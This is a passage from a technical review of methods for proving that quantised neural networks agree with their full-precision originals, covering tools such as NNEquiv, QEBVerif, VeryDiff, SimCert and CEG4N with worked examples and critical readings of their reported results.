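The method works best when the weights have barely changed. In 2021 tests, Teuber and colleagues found that ReluDiff quickly verified networks whose weights had gone from 32 to 16 bits, a mean change of about 0.00009. On retrained networks, where the mean change was about 0.48, it was much slower and timed out for small ε. Quantisation-aware training can also move the weights far from their original values, so it may make agreement harder to prove even when it improves accuracy.

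### Following each linear piece

The 2021 paper's own tool, NNEquiv, handles larger changes in the weights and networks of different shapes. It represents a region as a star set, made up of a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far one can move along them. It can apply a layer's weights to such a set exactly. When a ReLU could be either on or off, the tool splits the set in two and adds a constraint to each part.

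After the first network, NNEquiv has split the input region into pieces on which that network is a single linear function. It then sends each piece of the original region through the second network, which may split it further. Both networks are linear on every final piece, so a linear program can find the largest difference between their outputs. For top-1 equivalence, the tool takes the part of a piece where the first network scores class j highest and checks whether any other class can score higher than j in the second.

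The number of pieces can grow exponentially. Approximating some of the ReLUs and splitting only where necessary reduced the total time on nine pairs of networks from about 15 hours to 26 minutes. Four of the pairs came from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. NNEquiv was faster on all four than an earlier MILP method, which ran out of time on three. The MILP method was faster on four of five pairs of networks for 8-by-8-pixel digits.

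NNEquiv also found far more disagreements. It found a counterexample in 890 of 900 regions within two minutes each, while the MILP method found at most 315. But each region was centred on an input already known to cause a disagreement, so running both networks on that input would have been enough. The experiment compares the solvers' speed and gives little evidence of how well they find rare disagreements.

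None of the nine pairs came from quantisation, and Teuber and colleagues explain why quantisation suits this method poorly. Two nearly identical neurons switch on at nearly the same inputs, which creates extremely thin pieces. One solver returned different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. For simple rounding of weights, they recommend propagating the difference instead.

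### QEBVerif: rounded activations as well

Zhang and colleagues extended difference propagation to networks that round both weights and activations. Their tool, QEBVerif, tries to prove that the quantisation error stays below ε for every input in a region. It first computes an interval for the difference at each neuron. Before the activation function, this is

Ŵ·(difference from the previous layer) + (Ŵ − W)·h + (b̂ − b) ± s/2

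where W and b are the original weights and biases, Ŵ and b̂ the quantised ones, h the range of the original network's activations, and s the step of the activation grid. The last term allows for rounding the result to the nearest step.

The activation function adds further cases. Over a region, an original neuron may be always on, always off or either. A quantised neuron also has an upper limit, which it may always, sometimes or never reach, so it has six possible patterns. QEBVerif therefore needs rules for 18 combinations, compared with nine for ReluDiff.

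The small example from the first section illustrates the calculation. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and its largest error was 0.067 with rounded activations and 0.044 without. At the centre of the region, the inputs are 0.6 and 0.4. In the full-precision network, the first hidden neuron gives 1.2·0.6 − 0.2·0.4 = 0.64, the second gives 0, and the output is 0.3·0.64 = 0.192.

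The quantised network stores the two inputs as 9 and 6 and the first neuron's weights as 5 and −1. The sum is 5·9 − 6 = 39, which the hardware divides by 16 and rounds to 2. Activations are in steps of 0.25, so 2 represents 0.5. The quantised output weight is 0.25, so the output is 0.125, an error of 0.067. Most of the error comes from the hidden neuron, whose value was about 0.61 before rounding.

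Zhang and colleagues also work through a wider region, in which each stored input can vary by 3. Before the activation function, the difference at the first hidden neuron lies between −0.194 and 0.133, including an allowance of ±0.125 for rounding. At the output, the difference lies between −0.245 and 0.118. Running both networks on all 49 inputs gives differences from −0.152 to 0.002, so the output interval is correct but more than twice as wide as necessary. Subtracting the two networks' separate ranges would give a wider interval still, roughly −0.354 to 0.330.

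A second, symbolic version of the analysis keeps each bound as a linear formula in the inputs and converts it to numbers at the end, so more of the terms cancel. The table shows how many of 150 MNIST tasks each method proved without a solver. Inputs could vary by three grey levels, and the permitted error ranged from 1 to 8.

| Hidden layers | Bits | Separate ranges | Difference intervals | Symbolic differences |
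|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 neurons | 4 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 2 of 100 neurons | 8 | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 2 of 512 neurons | 4 | 2 | 2 | 35 |
| 2 of 512 neurons | 8 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 neurons | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 of 1,024 neurons | 8 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The largest network has about 4 million parameters, and the symbolic method took around five minutes per task on it. Some of the unproved tasks may be false, so the counts do not give a success rate. On one ACAS Xu network at 4 bits, the symbolic method did worse than separate ranges. At the smallest radius, it proved none of the 25 tasks, while separate ranges proved 15. The large rounding allowances built up from layer to layer, while the actual activations could only take values on a small grid.

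When the intervals are too wide, QEBVerif uses MILP. It encodes both networks together and checks whether any input in the region makes the error reach ε. This second stage makes the tool complete. The tool can add the intervals from the first stage to the constraints, which narrows the search.

Zhang and colleagues tested the full procedure on one ACAS Xu network and four MNIST networks, each at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. With a limit of one hour per task, the symbolic analysis alone proved 60.19% of the tasks. Adding MILP raised the share settled to 85.67%. Including the difference intervals settled 79 more tasks, bringing the share to 88.59%, although the intervals slowed the solver on some tasks.

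Even when these tests prove a bound, quantisation may still change the predicted class. For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only how much quantisation changes the score of the class that the original network predicts at the centre of the region. Suppose that class has a score of 5.0 and the runner-up has 4.0. If quantisation changes these scores to 4.9 and 5.2, the first has moved by only 0.1, but the network now predicts the other class.

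To use the margin rule, a developer would need to run the check for every class. This should be easy for the first stage, which already computes an interval for every output, but the MILP stage would have to solve more problems. The bounds would also need to be tight, because a bound of 8 on the error in every score guarantees the same prediction only for inputs whose margin exceeds 16.

### Zonotopes and constrained zonotopes

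A zonotope is a set in which each quantity equals a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range between −1 and 1. Unlike a list of intervals, it shows which quantities vary together. In the earlier example of two neurons that copy the same input, both equal 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the shared variable, so their difference is exactly 0.

Rounding and clipping turn a straight line into a staircase with flat ends, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly. Debbas and colleagues enclose the whole staircase in one sloping band:

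λx + μ − e ≤ y ≤ λx + μ + e

If the input range crosses at least one rounding threshold but does not reach a clipped end, they use λ = 1, μ = 0 and e = 0.5, because rounding to a whole number moves a value by at most 0.5. For ranges that reach a clipped end, they choose the slope that makes the band as narrow as possible. Treating rounding and clipping together adds one new variable per neuron instead of two.

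A constrained zonotope also cuts off parts of the band that no output can reach, such as values below zero or above the upper limit. This gives tighter bounds but requires linear programming. Debbas and colleagues compared both types with QEBVerif's symbolic method on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, using regions around one input. The table shows the average width of the error interval. A radius of 3 means each input could vary by 3/256.

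| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes gave bounds about 70–85% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65–80% less time. At larger radii, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower. Plain zonotopes took 1 to 3 milliseconds and were on average nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif.

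The advantage at small radii also depends on the bit width. At radius 6 and 6 bits, the constrained zonotope's interval was 5.1 wide and QEBVerif's was 34.3. At the same radius and 10 bits, QEBVerif's was narrower, at 2.8 wide compared with 3.7. The comparison leaves out QEBVerif's MILP stage, which can settle cases that its intervals cannot.

Many of these bounds are too wide to be useful. QEBVerif's ACAS Xu tests required errors below thresholds of 0.05 to 0.4, so even at the loosest threshold an interval had to be less than 0.8 wide to pass. The narrowest average in the table is 1.4. At radius 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the rounding error must have fallen considerably. This suggests that the bounds mostly reflect the looseness of the analysis. Debbas and colleagues analyse the two networks separately and subtract the results only at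 the end, which probably makes the bounds wider.

### Agreement where the original is confident

Teuber and colleagues' 2024 tool, VeryDiff, combines zonotopes with difference propagation. It keeps one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them, which starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example in which the third zonotope stays exactly zero, which proves the networks equivalent, while analysing each network separately accumulates error. The paper also adapts the method to robustness across the whole input space.

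For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff's median speedup over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons. For top-1 equivalence, tracking the difference between the two networks did not help. A top-1 check has to include inputs where the original network's top class is only just ahead, and there even a tiny difference can change the decision. A tight bound on the difference is useful only if the original's top class leads by some margin.

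Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed δ-top-1 equivalence. The networks must agree on every input in the region for which the original's confidence is at least δ, where δ is 0.5 or more. Confidence here means the output of softmax, a function that turns class scores z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

This condition implies a minimum margin. Dropping every term from the denominator except those for i and one rival j can only increase the fraction, so a confidence of at least δ requires

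zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

At δ = 0.9 the margin is at least 2.2, and at δ = 0.99 it is at least 4.6. Together with the margin rule, this means that if no score moves by more than 1, the networks agree wherever the original's confidence exceeds 88%. If scores can move by up to 2, the threshold rises to 98.2%.

With this definition, VeryDiff proved 327% more queries than α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speedup was more than 300-fold. These gains may not apply to fully quantised networks, because the method assumes piecewise linear networks and does not model rounded activations.

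A δ-top-1 proof covers every confident input in the region, including any that an attacker might choose. It does not cover less confident inputs, where quantisation changes most decisions. Its usefulness also depends on how reliable the original network's confidence is, since a network can be confidently wrong. The guarantee is not transitive, because confidence can fall between versions. An input with 95% confidence in the original may have only 60% in the 8-bit version, so a proof that the 4-bit version agrees with the 8-bit one above a 90% threshold would not cover it.

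### Agreement on most inputs

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way. It argues that rejecting a compressed network because of one rare input is too strict. Instead, it certifies that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the region, measured by volume.

SimCert first propagates the difference between the networks to obtain two linear functions of the input, one always below the true difference and one always above it. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers and bounds the chance that either function goes beyond ±ε. Earlier work on the robustness of single networks used Hoeffding's inequality for this step. For a random quantity whose range has width K, the chance of exceeding its average by t or more is at most

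exp(−2t² / K²)

SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of the variance σ² and the largest deviation from the average, M:

exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

The second bound is tighter when the variance is small, as one would expect if the two networks behave almost identically.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with one input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and they want the chance that it stays within ±0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees at least 13.9% and Bernstein's at least 23.6%. Calculating directly from the two lines gives a much better bound. The upper line never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is less than −0.556, which happens 22.2% of the time, so the chance should be at least 77.8%. With many inputs this exact calculation becomes harder, and general inequalities are more useful.

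SimCert's MNIST tests allowed 15 pixels to vary. For a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, SimCert certified a radius of 0.032 at γ = 99.99%, compared with 0.021 using Hoeffding's inequality. A CIFAR-10 experiment, which used pruning instead of quantisation, also included worst-case bounds from NeuroDiff. There, allowing 0.01% of the region to break the bound increased the certified radius by only 9–20%.

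This small gain has a considerable drawback. At a radius of 0.032, each of the 15 pixels can take about 17 grey levels, so there are roughly 3 × 10^18 possible images. A certificate for 99.99% of them would allow about 300 trillion exceptions without identifying any of them.

The percentage also depends on the assumed distribution, which treats the values within an input as independent. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly related, so real inputs could be exceptions far more often than 0.01% of the time. Random testing can give a similar result without assuming that pixels are independent. If 30,000 inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution all stay within the bound, then with 95% confidence at most 0.01% of inputs from that distribution break it. SimCert's result, however, does not depend on which inputs happen to be sampled.

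The transfer argument weakens in the same way. Suppose the original's margin exceeds 2ε throughout a region, and quantisation changes each of the ten class scores by at most ε on at least 99.99% of it. The exceptions for different scores may not overlap, so the quantised network is guaranteed to keep the original's class on only 99.9% of the region. That may be good enough for random sensor noise, if the noise matches the assumed distribution. It gives no protection against an attacker, who can search for an input in the remaining 0.1%.

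## 2022: choosing bit widths with counterexamples

An equivalence check can find a counterexample, an input on which the quantised network differs from the original, but the developer still has to find a better quantised network. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022) automated that step in *CEG4N* by using the counterexample to choose new bit widths.

The method of Matos and colleagues gives each layer its own bit width and alternates between a search and a check. The search looks for the smallest bit widths at which the quantised network agrees with the original on a short list of inputs. A verifier then checks whether the two networks agree on every input in a few small regions. If it finds a counterexample, the method adds that input to the list and searches again. They published a longer journal version in November 2023, with a second verifier and a revised search objective. Matos Júnior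 returned to the subject in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *An automated method for neural network quantization refinement*.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues used counterexamples to verify chip designs with too many states to search directly (*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*). Their program merges many states into a few, so that the simplified model can do everything the real design can, and possibly more. If the model is safe, so is the design. One of their examples is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The model merges green and yellow into "go". The real light always returns to red, but the model can stay on "go" for ever. This counterexample is spurious because the real light can't behave that way, so the program splits a merged state and checks again. A genuine counterexample ends the run, because it reveals a fault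 in the design.

CEG4N is closer to program synthesis. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a system in which a programmer leaves gaps in a program and can supply a simpler, slower version as a reference. A solver fills the gaps so that the program works on a few inputs, and a checker looks for any other input on which it fails. Suppose the program should double x by multiplying it by an unknown constant. If the only test input is 0, every constant works. Once the checker returns x = 3, only the constant 2 works. The method relies on the hypothesis that a few inputs are usually enough to rule out every wrong program. For part of the AES encryption cipher, the system found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying 600 candidates.

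In CEG4N, the bit widths are the gaps and the original network is the reference.

### The search for bit widths

The search tries to solve this problem:

minimise p₁·n₁ + p₂·n₂ + … + p_L·n_L

subject to

f_q(x) ≃ f(x) for every input x in H

n_min ≤ n_l ≤ n_max for every layer l

Here f is the original network, f_q the quantised one, n_l the bit width of layer l, and H the list of inputs. The sign ≃ stands for either top-1 equivalence or ε-equivalence, whichever the developer has chosen. H starts with a few ordinary samples, one per class in the journal version, and grows as the verifier finds counterexamples. Bit widths could range from 2 to 52 in the 2022 experiments and from 2 to 32 in the later ones.

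In 2022 the objective was the sum of the bit widths, with every p equal to 1. The journal version makes p proportional to the number of neurons in the layer, which favours small widths in large layers. The number of neurons is still a rough guide to memory, which depends on the number of weights. For example, a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 39,200 weights in its hidden layer and 500 in its output layer. Widths of 5 and 2 bits give an objective of 5·50 + 2·10 = 270, while widths of 4 and 8 give 280, so the search selects 5 and 2 over 4 and 8. But the weights then take up 197,000 bits, compared with 160,800 at widths of 4 and 8. Setting p to the number of weights would make the objective match the memory the weights use.

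Testing one candidate is quick because it only requires running two networks on a handful of inputs. But seven layers with 31 possible widths each give about 27.5 billion candidates, so Matos and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It keeps a small population of candidates, mixes and randomly changes their bit widths, and carries the best ones into the next generation. They ran it a hundred times at each of several settings. With seven layers, it found the best solution in none of the runs with 50 generations, 98% of those with 700 and all of those with 750.

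For the journal version, they chose the number of generations by running the algorithm with no counterexamples in H and checking that it gave every layer 2 bits. This is the easiest case, because any candidate is acceptable. Each counterexample adds a constraint and makes the problem harder, so the test is weak evidence of how well the algorithm does later in a run.

### The check over whole regions

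Each region contains every input whose coordinates all lie within r of those of a chosen sample. The verifier looks for an x in the region that satisfies

y = f(x), y′ = f_q(x), and not (y ≃ y′)

If there is no such x, the two networks agree throughout the region.

The 2022 version used ESBMC, the software verifier that gave no wrong verdicts in the tests by Manino and colleagues. CEG4N writes both networks as C code, replaces the sample with variables that can take any value in the region, and adds an assertion that the outputs match. ESBMC then translates the whole program into a formula for an SMT solver. ESBMC is a bounded model checker, which follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. This limit doesn't cause it to miss anything here, because the loops in a network's code have a fixed length.

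The journal version can also use NNEquiv, which cuts a region into pieces on which both networks are linear. Numerical errors could make its linear-programming solver discard a thin piece by mistake. Teuber and colleagues therefore have NNEquiv use an exact solver, which computes in fractions, to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it.

NNEquiv approximates some ReLUs, which can produce spurious counterexamples, so CEG4N runs both networks on each reported input before adding it to H. In the journal version, Matos and colleagues describe this test backwards, writing that they discard a counterexample if the two predictions diverge, when divergence is what makes it genuine. A program that followed the text would discard every genuine counterexample, and the search could keep returning the same candidate. They also write that the run halts with a solution if the verifier's formula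 holds, when it should halt if the formula is unsatisfiable. The bit widths did change after counterexamples in their experiments, so the mistakes are probably only in the wording.

A spurious counterexample provides neither a proof nor a new constraint, so the published procedure restarts the search with the same list and may propose the same candidate until time runs out. An alternative from abstraction refinement is to use the spurious counterexample to estimate which neurons matter most, then treat those neurons exactly in a second attempt. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) tried this in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, but it did not improve on their earlier method in their experiments.

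### The loop on two weights

The two-weight classifier from the first section is small enough that we can work through the loop by hand. It picks class A when 0.45·x1 − 0.60·x2 is positive. With x1 fixed at 1, the original boundary is at x2 = 0.75. The developer wants the quantised classifier to agree with the original on two regions: x2 = 0.69 ± 0.04, where the original always picks A, and x2 = 0.85 ± 0.04, where it always picks B. H starts with the centres of these regions. Both weights are in the same layer, so there is only one bit width to choose, and the search can try each width in turn.

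| Round | Values of x2 in H | Smallest width that agrees on H | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69, 0.85 | 4 bits | counterexample at 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.69, 0.72, 0.85 | 5 bits | proof for both regions |

In the first round, the 2-bit version fails at 0.85. The weight 0.45 becomes 0.60, so the score is 0.60 − 0.51 = +0.09 and the class is A instead of B. With 3 bits the weight becomes 0.40, so the score at 0.69 is 0.40 − 0.414 = −0.014 and the class is B instead of A. The 4-bit version classifies both centres correctly, but its boundary is at 0.714, inside the region around 0.69. At 0.72 its score is 0.429 − 0.432 = −0.003, so the class is B instead of A.

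Once 0.72 is in H, 4 bits no longer qualify. With 5 bits, the weight becomes 0.44 and the boundary moves to 0.733. In the region around 0.69, the hardest input is the upper end, 0.73, where the score is 0.44 − 0.438 = +0.002. In the region around 0.85, the hardest input is the lower end, 0.81, where the score is −0.046. Both scores have the correct sign, so the verifier proves agreement on both regions and the loop stops.

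CEG4N uses the "full range" step from the first section and would stop sooner. With 2 bits the boundary would be at 0.5, which the sample at 0.69 rules out. With 3 bits the boundary would not move, so the first candidate would agree with the original everywhere. This result depends on how a tie is rounded. If −3.5 became −3 instead of −4, the boundary would be at 1. With the full-range step, the largest weight in a layer always produces a tie, because dividing it by the step gives (2^b − 1)/2, which is halfway between two whole numbers.

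### When the loop stops

A run succeeds when the verifier proves agreement on every region. It fails if the search finds no bit widths for which the networks agree on H, or if the verifier refutes a candidate that already has the maximum width in every layer. It can also end without an answer if the verifier crashes or runs out of memory or time. The journal version allows 20 minutes for each region.

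The loop must end if the search is exhaustive and the verifier always reaches a correct answer, because there are only finitely many combinations of bit widths and each genuine counterexample permanently rules out at least the candidate that produced it. Jha and Seshia give the same guarantee for program synthesis with a finite set of candidates in *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014). They also prove that always returning the smallest counterexample does not increase the range of problems that synthesis can solve.

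The choice of counterexample can still affect the number of rounds. Suppose the developer adds a region from 0.71 to 0.79, which contains the original boundary. A counterexample at 0.735 rules out 3, 4 and 5 bits, while one at 0.7499 rules out every width from 3 to 12.

In exact arithmetic, every bit width has a counterexample on that region, so the run ends in failure. Under the rounding rule in the worked example, the boundary is at 11/15 with 5 bits, 23/31 with 6 and 47/63 with 7. The denominator is always odd, so the fraction never equals 3/4. Matos and colleagues assumed that some set of bit widths always makes the networks agree, which is reasonable for regions well inside one class but not for regions that cross a decision boundary.

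A failed search in CEG4N is also weaker evidence that no solution exists than it would be in ordinary program synthesis. According to course notes from the University of Washington, a synthesis solver that finds no candidate has shown that the unfinished program cannot express a solution. CEG4N searches with a genetic algorithm, which may miss a candidate that exists.

### What a success proves

Success means the quantised network gives the same class as the original for every input in the chosen regions, but it proves nothing about other inputs. At x2 = 0.74, the original classifier scores +0.006 and picks A, while the 5-bit version scores −0.004 and picks B.

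The regions also have to include the distinctions that matter to the developer. If the only region were the one around 0.69, the search would start with 2 bits and the verifier would accept them, because the 2-bit network outputs A throughout that region. But it also outputs A at 0.85.

For handwritten digits, the journal version uses ten regions, one per class, with r at most 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Each region covers at most a tenth of each pixel's range, so with 784 pixels the ten regions together cover at most one part in 10^783 of all possible images. This fraction exaggerates the problem because most possible images are meaningless noise, but another handwritten digit will still almost always differ from the sample for its class by more than 0.05 in some pixel. The proof therefore covers hardly any test images beyond the ten samples, and a certified network can still lose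 accuracy.

The 2022 paper is also inconsistent about the property it checks. Its formula requires the quantised network to give the sample's class throughout the region, but its example code compares the two networks' outputs. These tests are equivalent only if the original network assigns one class to the whole region. Otherwise, an exact copy of the original would fail the formula's test.

### Why the result may not be the smallest

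If the search always found the candidate with the fewest bits, and every input in H lay in one of the regions, then verifying that candidate would also prove that no equivalent network uses fewer bits. Any network that agrees with the original on all the regions also agrees with it on H, so it is among the candidates. The candidate with the fewest bits therefore uses no more bits than any equivalent network. The worked example tries every width, so 5 bits is the minimum there.

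The argument does not hold for a genetic algorithm, which can miss the most compact candidate, and Matos and colleagues acknowledge that CEG4N may not find the most compact network. Araújo, Albuquerque and colleagues, two of whom later worked on CEG4N, had warned in *Counterexample Guided Inductive Optimization* (2017) that genetic algorithms easily get trapped in local optima. These are solutions that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere.

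Matos and colleagues' optimisation method uses an SMT solver to check whether any solution has a lower objective value than the best one found so far. If one does, it becomes the new best and the solver searches again. The search ends when the solver proves that no solution has a lower value. The same approach could choose bit widths, but Matos and colleagues expected it to be too slow. Verification alone produced large formulas and long running times, so they kept the bit-width search separate from verification and left a combined encoding for future work.

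### More bits can undo a proof

In the earlier comparison of bit widths, the quantised classifier gave the same class as the original throughout the region around 0.69 at 2 and 5 bits, but not at 3 or 4. A developer who started at 8 bits and worked down until a check failed would settle on 5 bits and miss the 2-bit solution.

One argument for using a genetic algorithm is that it can jump over such gaps. But it works best when small changes to a good candidate produce another good candidate, which may not happen here. In a network with several layers, the rounding errors of one layer can partly cancel those of another, so giving one layer more bits can make the output less accurate.

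Hardware often works with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, but CEG4N might choose 5 bits for one layer and 7 for the next. If an engineer rounded the original weights again at 8 bits, the resulting network would need a new proof. In the example, the 5-bit version stores the weights as 11 and −15, while an 8-bit version would store 95 and −127. The engineer could instead store 11 and −15 in 8-bit slots and keep the old scale factor. That preserves the network and its proof but loses the memory saved by using 5 bits.

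### Low-bit activations and floating-point rounding

Because CEG4N rounds only weights and biases, its proofs do not cover hardware that also rounds the activations. Suppose a chip stores the inputs of the 5-bit classifier in 4 unsigned bits, in steps of 1/15. Then x1 = 1 becomes 15, and every x2 between 0.70 and 0.73 becomes 11. The score in whole numbers is

11·15 − 15·11 = 0

which is not positive, so the classifier picks B. The proof had established class A for all of these inputs. With 3-bit or 8-bit inputs, the classifier happens to agree with the original on both regions again.

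Floating-point rounding causes a smaller mismatch between the search and the verifier. The search runs the networks in PyTorch, while the C code from 2022 uses 64-bit arithmetic. Matos and colleagues treat the versions as equivalent because they share weights, biases and activation functions. But an input very close to a boundary might be a counterexample only in the verifier's version, and adding it to H would fail to rule out the candidate. This doesn't happen in the worked example in 32-bit arithmetic, because the smallest score in either region, 0.002, is far larger than the rounding error.

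Matos and colleagues plan to try networks that compute entirely in whole numbers. They also suggest adding QEBVerif to the framework, although they note that it would be hard to extend to top-1 equivalence.

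## 2022 to 2024: what the experiments on counterexample-guided quantisation found

### The 2022 tests

In the first published tests of CEG4N, the loop never needed a second round. Matos and colleagues tried the 2022 version on ten small networks. One identified iris species from four flower measurements, two identified wheat varieties from seven grain measurements, five were ACAS Xu networks, and two classified MNIST digits. They tested each MNIST network three times, allowing 5, 10 or all 784 pixels to vary.

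Twelve of the 14 runs succeeded, all with the first bit widths that the search proposed. The iris, wheat and MNIST networks got 2 to 4 bits per layer, and the ACAS Xu networks got 5 to 14. Both runs on full MNIST images timed out, although the paper's text mentions four timeouts. The verifier had already verified the same bit widths when only 10 pixels could vary, so the full-image runs probably failed because the larger region took too long to check.

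These results show that a search followed by a single check can work on small networks. They give no evidence that counterexamples help, because the verifier never found one.

### The journal tests

The journal version reported a much harder test. Matos and colleagues ran each of two verifiers, ESBMC and NNEquiv, 81 times, on 27 networks with three sizes of region. The region's radius r was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for ACAS Xu and 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 for the other networks.

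| Data | Networks | Runs per verifier | Successes with ESBMC | Successes with NNEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Wheat | 4 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| MNIST | 9 | 27 | 0 | 10 |
| ACAS Xu | 9 | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 81 | 17 | 33 |

The abstract states that the method "successfully quantizes the networks in the chosen evaluation set", but the paper's tables show that it produced a verified copy of 16 of the 27 networks for at least one radius.

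Most failures were timeouts, 55 with ESBMC and 30 with NNEquiv. NNEquiv succeeded on six of the nine MNIST networks at the smallest radius, three at the middle one and one at the largest. The three networks it never completed had several layers of 256 neurons, while the other six had a single hidden layer of at most 50 neurons. On the CIFAR-10 networks, every ESBMC run timed out, and the NNEquiv runs ended in software errors or in a search that found no bit widths.

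This time the loop did use counterexamples in 30 of the 50 successful runs, where the verifier rejected at least one candidate before accepting another. One run on a wheat network took 13 rounds. For an MNIST network with 10 hidden neurons, larger regions required more bits and more rounds. At radius 0.01 the first candidate passed, with 3 and 4 bits. At 0.03 the second passed, with 3 and 6 bits. At 0.05 the loop took seven rounds and ended with 17 and 21 bits, which leaves the weights at more than half their original 32-bit size.

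### Failures of the search

The ACAS Xu results were far worse than in 2022, when quantisation succeeded for all five networks. One difference is that the 2022 tests required only that the quantised network predict the same class as the original, while the journal version required every score to stay within 0.05 of the original.

In 16 of the 54 ACAS Xu runs, however, the search stopped in the first round without producing a candidate for the verifier to check. Matos and colleagues suggest that some of these networks are highly sensitive to quantisation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the search could use up to 32 bits per layer. With 32 bits in every layer, the rounding is about as fine as that of the original floating-point weights, so the scores should barely change. The genetic algorithm almost certainly missed an acceptable candidate.

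The results also varied between runs on the same network. For one ACAS Xu network, the first candidate had 2 bits in all seven layers in some runs and 5, 9, 4, 2, 6, 4 and 4 bits in another. The first search depends on the starting samples and not on the radius or the verifier, so if the samples were the same, it should have returned the 2-bit candidate every time.

### Two verifiers, two answers

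The choice of verifier sometimes changed the result dramatically. The table shows the bit widths for each layer and the number of rounds.

| Network | Radius | ESBMC | NNEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two layers of 4 neurons | 0.05 | 12, 10, 10 (11 rounds) | 4, 2, 3 (3 rounds) |
| Iris, two layers of 10 | 0.05 | 8, 7, 9 (7 rounds) | 3, 2, 4 (2 rounds) |
| Iris, two layers of 15 | 0.05 | none found (8 rounds) | 2, 2, 3 (1 round) |
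| Wheat, one layer of 4 | 0.05 | 12, 13 (9 rounds) | 4, 4 (2 rounds) |
| Wheat, one layer of 10 | 0.03 | 18, 12 (13 rounds) | 4, 3 (2 rounds) |

Different counterexamples alone should not cause such gaps. In the first row, if both runs used the same regions and NNEquiv's proof was correct, the network with 4, 2 and 3 bits agrees with the original everywhere in those regions, so no genuine counterexample from ESBMC could rule it out. Yet the search with ESBMC returned a network with more bits in every layer, even though the search minimises bits.

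The genetic algorithm may have missed the smaller candidate, as it seems to have done on ACAS Xu, but this explanation is less convincing for the wheat networks. They have only two layers, and therefore 961 (31²) possible combinations, and the algorithm ran for 1,000 generations. In the 2022 tuning tests, which allowed more combinations, it found the best two-layer solution within 200 generations in all 100 trials.

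The regions may also have differed, because Matos and colleagues chose the samples at random. But the two verifiers often started from identical bit widths on the same network, which suggests that at least the starting samples were the same.

The remaining possibility is that one verifier was wrong. Matos and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to counterexamples that ESBMC can find and NNEquiv cannot. Missing one is harmless if NNEquiv finds another for the same bad candidate, but if it misses them all, it will accept a network it should reject.

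Results on the iris network with two layers of 15 neurons give some reason to suspect a verifier error. In all five successful runs, the first candidate had 2, 2 and 3 bits, and the verifier accepted it at once. The sixth run, which used ESBMC at radius 0.05, failed after eight rounds. If that run began with the same candidate and the same regions, ESBMC refuted a network that NNEquiv had accepted as equivalent. CEG4N tests each counterexample on both networks before using it, so the error would more likely be in NNEquiv. Running ESBMC's counterexamples through the networks that NNEquiv accepted would show whether NNEquiv was wrong, but Matos and colleagues do not report such a test.

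### Accuracy compared with GPFQ

Both papers compare CEG4N with GPFQ, a post-training method by Jinjie Zhang, Yixuan Zhou and Rayan Saab. GPFQ quantises one neuron at a time, choosing rounded weights that keep the neuron's output close to the original on sample data. It does not check whether the quantised network agrees with the original.

In 2022, CEG4N was much more accurate on the iris and wheat networks, and GPFQ was better on the two MNIST networks. The abstract claims "up to 72% better accuracy" for CEG4N, and the abstract of the journal version raises this to 163%. Both figures come from iris networks:

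2022: (83.33 − 23.33) / 83.33 = 72%

2023: (96.67 − 36.67) / 36.67 = 163%

The gap is 60 percentage points in both cases. The percentage more than doubled mainly because the first calculation divides by CEG4N's accuracy and the second divides by GPFQ's. With the second formula, the 2022 result would have been 257%.

The accuracies also fit a test set of only 30 flowers. If that was its size, CEG4N classified 25 correctly to GPFQ's 7 in the first case, and 29 to GPFQ's 11 in the second. Both headline figures would then come from a difference of 18 flowers. Guessing among three equally common species would get about 10 right, so GPFQ practically failed on these networks. Matos and colleagues give two reasons: GPFQ needs representative data, which a small dataset may not provide, and small networks are more sensitive to rounding.

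The accuracy tables also do not give GPFQ's bit widths, so a reader cannot tell whether the two methods produced networks of similar size. GPFQ does not use the radius of the regions, yet its accuracy on one wheat network was 60%, 86% and 57% in the rows for the three radii. Some other setting, perhaps the bit width, must have changed.

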